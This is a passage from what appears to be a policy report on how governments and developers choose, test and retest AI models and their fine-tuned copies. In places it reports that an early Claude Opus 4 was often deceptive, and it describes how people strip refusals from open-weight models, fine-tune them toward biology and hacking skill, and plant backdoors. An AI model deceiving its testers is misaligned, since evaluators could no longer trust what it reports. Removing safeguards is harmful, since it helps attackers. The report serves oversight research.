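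Members of both parties took the reports seriously. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models in particular and said its findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe systems. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the reported ban and CAISI's reported removal of documents about its testing agreements with companies.

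Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected on broader grounds. She said that NIST and CAISI are civilian bodies whose work is meant for the public, and that officials were now censoring it. She argued that when the government evaluates drugs or vehicle safety, it publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that outsiders can eventually review.

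If officials did give the order, it was either partial or short-lived. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and the one on GLM-5.3 in September. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That was an overstatement, given the September report, but it is closer to the truth for the weeks since then. NIST's news list shows no model assessment after the one on GLM-5.3, although the centre has issued guidance on preparing for incidents and on measuring uplift.

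The order cannot be the main reason for the lack of American reports, because CAISI had published none in the year before June 2026 either. At most, the order may have stopped the centre from starting to publish them.

#### Who decides what comes out

The Associated Press story was mainly about who is in charge of the centre. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is formally part of the Commerce Department and has had no permanent director since July. Some critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

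A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the centre about six months before. If both accounts are right, Cairncross helped stop the centre's publications while also helping to run it.

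Neither account shows that anyone has changed a result. But officials could still give the public a misleading picture by choosing which results to publish. A White House that wants American companies to sell more AI abroad has an obvious reason to prefer reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, and to hold back a report showing that an American model's safeguards are no better than a Chinese model's.

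### What other governments publish

UK AISI's public record is more balanced. Between January 2025 and late October 2026, it published seven posts whose title or summary names the general-purpose models it tested. Five are about American models and two are about Chinese models, one of which is the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

UK AISI has also published unflattering results about American companies that give it access. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. An earlier post covered a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Relying on voluntary access therefore doesn't prevent UK AISI from publishing at least some bad news. Its published results still have a gap for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Both governments have published more about foreign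 developers than about their leading domestic one, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic had all published tests of GLM-5.3 by the time Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results, which 日本時事新聞 reported. A second test of a model is valuable because testers make mistakes and use different methods. But an evaluator interested only in hacking ability would probably learn more from testing an untested model than from running a fourth test on the same one.

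### When it matters who built a model

The best reason to select by nationality is that some dangers depend on what a developer wants, or on what its government can make it do. A state that wants to influence foreign readers or spy on foreign companies has more ways to pressure developers at home than abroad. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking support this. Its answers agreed with the Communist Party's talking points far more in Chinese than in English, which a general ranking by ability would not have revealed. An evaluator who knows where a model comes from can choose more relevant questions and ask them in the right languages.

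The argument is weaker for backdoors than it first appears. UK AISI's work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from, may be easier than researchers had believed. A hostile government might therefore be able to put a backdoor into an American model. A developer's nationality still helps predict the risk, because a developer can plant a backdoor more reliably than an outsider can, but it is a poor reason not to check American models for backdoors.

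Once a model's weights are public, its developer's nationality has little effect on the hacking risk. GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a criminal if an American company had released it. Nationality is most relevant to the political tests, but the two most recent CAISI reports omit those and cover only hacking.

### Models outside the two main groups

Evaluators who select models by nationality can easily overlook those from countries other than the US and its adversaries. For example, neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a report since January 2025 that names a model from France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere. The EU's AI Office could use its powers on Mistral, and France and Canada both have their own institutes. But each of these bodies might reasonably assume that another is handling the model.

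American open-weight models are a larger gap because some have many users. CAISI's figures are a good reason for a report on gpt-oss. It scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on one hacking benchmark, Cybench (49.5% against 40.0%), but lower on another, CVE-Bench (42.2% against 50.5%). In the month after each model's release, people downloaded gpt-oss more than 20 times as often as Kimi K2 Thinking. An attacker looking for a free model in late 2025 could sensibly have considered either, but CAISI published a separate report only on Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese model.

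Even among Chinese models, CAISI has mostly reported on those at or near the top in ability, which leaves out popular models that don't lead any ranking. Many companies and researchers use Alibaba's Qwen models, for instance, but the Kimi K2 Thinking report includes a Qwen model only as a comparison in the censorship test.

Leaving out popular models could be a serious mistake when assessing political influence, because a model's influence depends on how many people use it as well as how biased it is. Suppose one model repeats a government's talking points in 26% of its answers to political questions, and another does so in only 3% but answers 20 times as many. The second would repeat them more than twice as often overall (20 × 0.03 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2.3). An evaluator that tested only the most capable Chinese model, or the most biased one, would miss the larger source of influence.

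## How deeply a model is tested, and when it is tested again

After choosing a model, an evaluator has to decide how much work to put into testing it. Because developers keep changing their models, it also has to decide how long to rely on the result.

### Three tiers of testing

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers. A worrying or surprising result at one tier leads to more intensive work at the next.

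| Tier | What testers do | Time needed | What moves a model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting | Nothing, since testing starts here |
| 2. Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks | Tier 1 suggests a dangerous ability has risen above the previous best |
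| 3. Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results in tier 2 |

The institute called the tiers a work in progress and an "ideal end state", so it may not have applied them to every model at the time, and its practice may have changed since.

Testing a model through all three tiers in order would probably take more than a month. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and test methods. An evaluator with 20 business days could finish the first two tiers but might have only a week or two left for the third.

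UK AISI tries to save time by designing its tests, reviewing them and drafting the report before it receives the model. This lets testers start at once and makes it harder for them to adjust the method to suit the results. But tests written in advance mostly cover dangers staff had already thought of.

The rule for moving a model from tier 1 to tier 2 also has a weakness, because it compares the model with the previous best. This works well for finding new abilities, but less well for open-weight models that only match the closed models of a few months earlier, because anyone can run them without safeguards. Applied strictly, the rule could have stopped GLM-5.3 at tier 1. UK AISI does not seem to apply it that strictly, since it ran its long network attack on GLM-5.2, which also trailed the best closed models.

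### How misses add up between tiers

Suppose tier 1 flags 80% of dangerous models and tier 2 catches 90% of those passed on to it. Of 100 dangerous models, tier 1 would flag 80 and tier 2 would catch 72 of those. The evaluator would miss 28, even if tier 3 never made a mistake. Twenty of the 28 would drop out at tier 1, the cheapest stage, so better expert red-teaming could not catch them.

If the evaluator set a lower bar at tier 1, it would miss fewer dangerous models but send more harmless ones to tier 2. Suppose it screens 200 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and tier 1 flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Tier 2 would receive 34 models (16 dangerous and 18 harmless) and catch about 14 of the dangerous ones. If the bar were low enough to flag 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones, tier 2 would receive 73 models and catch about 17 of the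 dangerous ones. The evaluator would run 39 extra tests, each taking one or two weeks, to find about three more dangerous models.

These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The AI Security Institute listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question. An evaluator could estimate its miss rate by giving deeper tests to some models that passed tier 1.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the policies of several developers that start with preliminary tests and test a model more deeply only if the results call for it. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also relies partly on other companies' tests. If one of its models scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that testers have found to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too.

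This presumption depends on how well the testers elicited each model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it hasn't. OpenAI still uses some automated tests to help rule out a crossing, which is defensible if the company leaves a wide enough margin. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

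### What prompts a second test

UK AISI has proposed retesting a model in three situations. The first is when the model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release. The second is a significant change to the system, such as a web search tool, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or a new option for customers to fine-tune it. The third is an advance elsewhere, such as a new agent framework or a new way around safeguards. In that case, the old result may no longer be a good guide to the danger, even if the model's weights have not changed.

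Developers' rules for repeating their own assessments vary more. The table uses the policies METR collected, together with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and the EU Code.

| Policy | Change that prompts a fuller assessment | Regular check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold rise in "effective compute" | After six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |
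| Anthropic, July 2026 | Released model is "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed publicly | Risk report every 3–6 months |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Evidence that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Decision every six months on whether to update the report |
| Microsoft | Frontier abilities in a preliminary test | Preliminary test at least every six months |
| Naver | Sixfold rise in performance | Every three months |
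| EU Code | Evidence that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Updated report every six months for the most capable models |

Anthropic's old fourfold rule was based on effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. The rule set a number that outsiders could discuss, whereas the newer policy's phrase "significantly more capable" leaves the decision to the company's judgement. The newer policy does have a firmer schedule, with risk reports published at regular intervals instead of with each release. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic has on public sale at the time.

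A company may be slow to call a change significant if doing so would be expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have required very costly protections or even a pause. An extra round of testing costs much less than a pause, but it can still delay a launch.

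Under the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools "have not changed" since the last one. OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed, which is a looser condition and doesn't mention tendencies or tools. Under both texts, a developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month.

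Older models can drop out of these schedules while people are still using them. Google DeepMind's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for further assessments of new versions only until the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. The Code's six-monthly requirement also covers only a developer's most capable models. Either rule could leave out a cheaper old model with millions of users, although the Code still requires an update if something materially undermines the case for the model's safety.

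#### How often evaluators go back

There is little public evidence of how often outside evaluators repeat a test. None of CAISI's six reports since the start of 2025 is a second full assessment of a model it had already covered. The closest is its report on GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2 but which Z.ai had announced under a new name. If Z.ai had made the same change without announcing it, CAISI might have had no reason to test the changed model.

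Evaluators do retest older models for comparison, as CAISI did with two DeepSeek models when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. UK AISI has periodically run its automated and agent tests on publicly available systems to establish baselines. These retests are useful, but most are light, and evaluators choose the models to help them assess a newer one.

### Exemptions for models similar to earlier ones

Under the Code, a developer needs independent external evaluators, in addition to its own testers, for each systemic risk it assesses. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any.

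To use the first exemption, the developer has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, apart from negligible measurement error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

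A model can therefore be exempt for biological weapons but still need outside testers for hacking. The rule makes most sense for a family of models. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of Anthropic releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the others similar protections, it has very little left to do for them. Relying on the largest model's results saves scarce testing time and is usually reasonable for dangers that depend on ability. It is less reassuring about behaviour, since a smaller model may be easier to trick.

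The developer itself makes the comparison that the exemption depends on, using light benchmarks, and justifies it in a report to the EU's AI Office. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore overstates what the developer has to prove when it summarises the exemption as applying to a model "already proven comparably safe". If the model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer does not have to publish a summary of its report, so the public may never learn which reference model it used.

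The reference model may not have had a full assessment either. Samwald and colleagues let a developer use a model as the reference if it was on the market before they published the chapter in July 2025, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This probably helps only with fairly weak new models, because a stronger one would outscore the old reference on the benchmarks. If a reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

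The second exemption could become important if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. If the developer found an evaluator only at the end of the call and then allowed 20 business days for testing, the two steps would take about 56 calendar days. GLM-5.3 was released 59 days after GLM-5.2. A developer that releases models at that pace needs to look for testers while it is still training the model. If it finds none, it may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

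### GPT-4.1, released without a safety report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API in April 2025 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. The company had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. When asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a policy OpenAI had revised that month, which covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that an existing safeguards report doesn't address.

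There was a reasonable argument for treating GPT-4.1 this way. The policy gives o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, as examples of frontier models. If the company had already examined the worst dangers of a stronger model, it might have learned little by repeating all the work for a weaker one. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and its *Preparedness Framework* says that frequent deployments require "scalable evaluations", meaning tests the company can run many times without adding staff at the same rate.

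GPT-4.1 was a large step up from GPT-4o, the model that many businesses were likely to replace with it. It scored 21.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. But it was not necessarily an advance on the best model OpenAI had, so whether it counts as a big change depends on which model it is compared with.

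SplxAI, a company that sells AI red-teaming, tested what might happen when a business switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. It built a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security instructions that had worked fairly well on GPT-4o, and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers got better results by writing new instructions from scratch, which took four to five hours.

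This shows that a model can be more capable than its predecessor but less secure in the same product, and that a test aimed only at the worst dangers can miss the difference. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could help cause a catastrophe, which is what OpenAI's policy is about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but said OpenAI should have been clearer about dropping an earlier commitment to test them.

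The number of people using GPT-4.1 also grew after the decision. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had planned to offer the model only through its API but later added it to ChatGPT because users asked for it. The model's effect on the public became much larger without requiring a change to its weights, so a retest rule based only on ability would not have triggered a new test.

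### Small updates that add up to a large one

Suppose a company orders a full assessment whenever an update at least doubles a model's odds of completing a dangerous task. It then makes five updates, each raising the odds by 50%. None of them triggers a full assessment, but together they multiply the odds by about 7.6 (1.5⁵). A model that completed the task 10% of the time before the updates would complete it about 46% of the time afterward.

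A cumulative trigger compares each update with the last version that had a full assessment, not with the version just before it. In this example, after the second update the odds would be 2.25 times the starting level, so the company would have to test the model when its success rate was only 20%. It would then compare later updates with that version, and test again after the fourth update.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. With error margins of 28 points, like those on CAISI's ability scores, an evaluator could not reliably distinguish two models whose scores were 30 points apart. Four updates of 30 points each would add 120 points, roughly doubling the odds of success on a given task (10^(120/400) ≈ 2). An evaluator who compared each version only with the previous one might conclude each time that nothing had changed.

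Models are released in quick succession. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed by the end of June. Outside evaluators tested several of these models, so the series is not an example of a large untested change. But UK AISI could not easily have given each one several weeks of expert work while keeping up with other developers.

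Several of the policies already include something close to a cumulative trigger. Anthropic's 2025 rule compared a model with the last one that was comprehensively assessed. It also had a six-month limit, because the company had no good way to measure the combined effect of fine-tuning and other improvements. GLM-5.3's large gain from post-training alone suggests the limit was a sensible precaution.

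Under its current policy, Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. That analysis can appear in a system card, so if Anthropic included a short one for every small release, each release could raise the baseline for the next, even if none had been tested deeply. The regular risk reports limit how long this could go on, though some of the tests in them may not be new.

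The EU Code seems to prevent this kind of drift between separate models. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, so a model that used the exemption to skip part of it presumably can't become the next reference, and the developer would have to keep comparing new models with the original. For updates to a single model, the Code instead relies on the developer to notice when changes have materially undermined its case.

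An outside evaluator can use a cumulative trigger without the developer's agreement, as long as it has access to the model and has kept its old tests. It could rerun a fixed set of tasks on each major release and compare the scores with those of the last version it examined in depth. A calendar limit would still be useful, because the fixed tasks might not cover a skill that has improved.

### The version tested and the version released

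An evaluator that wants to finish before a launch usually has to start on an unfinished model. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the version the developer will release. It acknowledged nobody had settled how similar a proxy needs to be, or how to check that results from the proxy still apply to the released model.

An early version of a model can behave very differently from the version that is released. Apollo Research found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was deceptive so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, according to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. The early test was useful because Anthropic could still change the model, but someone had to test the later version to find out whether the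 fix had worked.

If an early version of a model passes and further training then gives it a dangerous skill, the skill may go unnoticed because neither the developer nor the evaluator has an obvious reason to repeat the test. For this reason, the Code says that when a developer deliberately makes a change large enough to require an updated report, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This rule still depends on the developer recognising that the change is large enough.

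Two versions of a model can also have identical weights but differ as products, and CAISI said this might be true of its own copy of GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's service. A service may add hidden instructions, tools or filters that are missing from a downloaded copy. An evaluator can check that its copy of an open-weight model has the same files as everyone else's, but it usually has to rely on the developer to say which version of a closed model it is testing, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

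Evaluators could partly check whether the released model is the same as the early version they tested by setting aside a few tasks that they don't mind the developer seeing. They would run these tasks on the early version, then again on launch day as ordinary customers. Matching scores would not prove that the two versions were the same, but a clear difference would be a good reason to repeat the more expensive tests.

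## Fine-tuned copies made by other people

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people alter them and publish the resulting models, called derivatives. An evaluator that tests only the original misses all of these derivatives, but there are far too many to test one by one.

### How many copies there are

The best counts come from Hugging Face, which hosted more than 3 million public models of all kinds at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives, with over 170,000. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put Qwen's total at 151,448 and Google's at 82,506, and found that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, an evaluator that ran a three-day automated test on each new derivative would have about 600 tests running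 at any time for Qwen alone.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Tagging may explain part of the difference. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model that uses Qwen as a tag. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and leaves out copies that merely convert a model for use on personal computers. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

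People also fine-tune models that have already been fine-tuned. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep. Their figures imply that about 41,000 of the fine-tuned models, or 21%, were made from another fine-tuned model. The true totals are higher, because the researchers could count only links that uploaders declared.

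Evaluators can't rely on uploaders' descriptions to learn what changed. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had documentation containing text that indicated software had written the documentation.

Most copies have hardly any users. By the summer of 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 models, many of little interest to safety evaluators. Models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. One small model that helps software search text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026),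 a summary of the same report. An evaluator that chose derivatives by downloads alone would spend most of its time on models like this one, so it would need to screen them by size or ability first.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. (Hugging Face's March report attributes the same share to 200 models, apparently because Longpre and colleagues built their sample from the 200 most downloaded models of each week.) Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models had over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. An evaluator could therefore keep track of many popular copies by watching a few accounts. The evaluator would have to test them quickly, since Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, not much longer than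 a full set of tests takes.

### What each kind of change can do

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a particular job better, such as answering customers' questions or writing in a certain style, but they can accidentally make it more dangerous. Training in general science or computer security may also improve skills an attacker could use. If the new examples contain no refusals, the model may become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

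Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose. This used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier and more popular, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored about zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained an internal copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Removing only the refusals left the model's general abilities intact. Evaluators can therefore learn little about the copies of an open-weight model from its good refusal rate. Removal matters less for a model like GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

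Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, but less than 0.4 terabytes at 4 bits. A compressed copy is usually slightly less capable than the original, so the original's test scores are a reasonable upper limit for the copy's. The danger comes mainly from more people being able to run it. Compressed models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. These models can still do serious work. For example, Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, according to The AI Wire.

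Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. A merged model might have one parent's hacking skill and another's lack of refusals, although it can also just work badly. An evaluator that has tested each parent can't be sure how the merged model will behave. But merged models made up only 1.3% of downloads in 2025.

Distillation trains one model on the output of another, so abilities can pass between models whose weights are unrelated. One "uncensored" model on Hugging Face began as a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on the output of R1, and someone else then removed the refusals. A family tree based on weights would list it under Qwen, but some of its ability came from DeepSeek. To judge the model from its ancestors, an evaluator would have to know about both Qwen and R1.

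### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An evaluator can test the parent model in the most dangerous form someone could plausibly give it, instead of testing each copy. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

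OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. For biology, they trained the model to answer specialist questions with the help of a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser, and kept harder, professional-level challenges for the final test.

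The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

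| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 |
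| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. The hacking training had little effect, raising scores on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it found useful information with the browser only 4% of the time.

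According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either field, and OpenAI released it. The margin in biology may have been small. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in that field, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 on the outside tests.

The comparison with other open-weight models is less informative, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training. They acknowledged that this underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities. They also warned against relying only on such comparisons, since models could gradually become dangerous even if each release was only slightly more capable than the last.

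### Can the result cover every copy?

If the parent stays below a danger threshold even after harmful fine-tuning, an evaluator might infer that all its copies will too. That would be extremely efficient, because one difficult test could replace thousands of easy ones. The inference needs three premises:

1. The tester's fine-tuning is at least as strong as any outsider's.
2. Methods do not improve after the test.
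3. Outsiders do not add data, tools or other models' skills that the tester lacked.

#### How strong the tester's attempt was

OpenAI was probably better at training models than almost anyone who would download gpt-oss, so the first premise is plausible for this test. But Wallace and colleagues listed several ways they might have fallen short. Their specialist training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used fairly simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved models' performance with more elaborate ones.

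The hacking scores did not improve, and it is unclear whether this was because gpt-oss was close to its limit or because the training was poorly suited to the task. The researchers favoured the first explanation, because most of the model's mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and it had already had extensive training in working as an agent.

Z.ai's large gains in hacking between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from post-training, show why a failed attempt to improve a model is weak evidence that it has reached its limit. If an evaluator had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and, like OpenAI, achieved only a small improvement in hacking, it could easily have concluded that the model couldn't get much better, two months before Z.ai proved otherwise. Z.ai knew its model better than any outsider did, but a well-funded company or government could have tried something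 similar with the public weights.

Independent evaluators would also struggle to match OpenAI's effort. A test using $1 million of computing would take 7% to 10% of CAISI's annual budget, if that budget is between $10 million and $15 million. Developers are better placed to do the work, but not all of them publish anything comparable. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

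#### What happens as methods improve

The second premise is false over any long period. Published weights stay available, while people keep finding better ways to train and use them. For example, WBUR reports that removing a model's refusals once required an expert, but many more people can now do it.

Attackers can also get more out of an unchanged model by running it for longer. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought this would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for someone searching published software for flaws. As computing gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford this many attempts.

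A worst-case result therefore needs a date and a safety margin. A result from August 2025 was good evidence about what people could do with gpt-oss that autumn, but it is much weaker evidence about what they can do in December 2026. The evaluator could repeat the test when a much better training method or scaffold appears, even if the parent model has not changed. This would be far less work than testing every new copy.

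#### What outsiders can add

OpenAI's biology results show that a tool can make a large difference, since the browser was one of the two main sources of improvement. The test could not cover specialist software or agent systems that the researchers did not try.

The evidence about extra data is more reassuring. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data in gpt-oss's original training by about half. To estimate how much an attacker could gain by restoring it, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. With both models' refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Restoring the data might therefore add little, although the researchers did not test this directly. Filtering may matter more in specialised models. UK AISI found it effective in protein models, but not necessarily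 durable against fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested a form of distillation. They trained gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by an early version of o3, but gpt-oss's scores did not improve. This is useful evidence against the idea that anyone can make a weak model dangerous by training it on a stronger model's output. But the stronger model in this test dated from 2025 and was well below OpenAI's danger threshold for hacking. Much stronger models were available by the end of 2026, and training on their output might be more effective.

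The inference is also limited to what copies are able to do. Someone who publishes a copy can plant a backdoor in it or train it to promote a fraud, and no test of the parent could reveal this. A popular copy from an unknown uploader may therefore deserve its own test, even if the parent was safe in worst-case testing.

Worst-case testing is a sensible default for ordinary fine-tuned and compressed copies, as long as the parent model stays well below the threshold. It is less reliable for merged models, models trained on a stronger model's output, and models that have had extensive further training. Evaluators would learn most from testing these copies separately.

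### Who is answerable for a copy

In the European Union, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become legally responsible as the provider of a new model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Very few derivatives are likely to reach the threshold. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, retraining a whole model takes as many operations per token as the original training did, so it would need more than a third as many tokens to reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a third of that is about 4.9 trillion. A fairly large fine-tuning project might use 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens, which is about 1/50,000 of that amount. Compression and merging usually involve little or no training,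 so they would not come close to the threshold.

Only a well-funded organisation that continued a model's main training on a huge amount of new text would be likely to cross the threshold. If rented computers perform 7 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per dollar, a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would cost about $1.6 million, which the attacker in OpenAI's study might have been able to afford. But even if as many as one in 10,000 of Qwen's derivatives crossed the threshold, that would be only 17 models.

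The rule is a sensible way to spare hobbyists a large company's paperwork. But it depends on how much compute the modifier uses, which is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model becomes. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute without counting as its provider under the rule.

Licences do not reliably limit how derivatives are used. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and that the new licence tended to be looser. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often one of two common licences that contain no such restrictions. Some uploaders may be breaking Gemma's terms, but Google would have to find them and enforce the licence.

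For nearly all copies, therefore, only the original developer is likely to have had a legal duty to assess the model's most serious risks, and some developers have no such duty. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, probably fell below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated it a systemic-risk model on other grounds, the AI Act would not require Z.ai, or anyone who published an altered version, to assess those risks.

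## The software that turns a model into an agent

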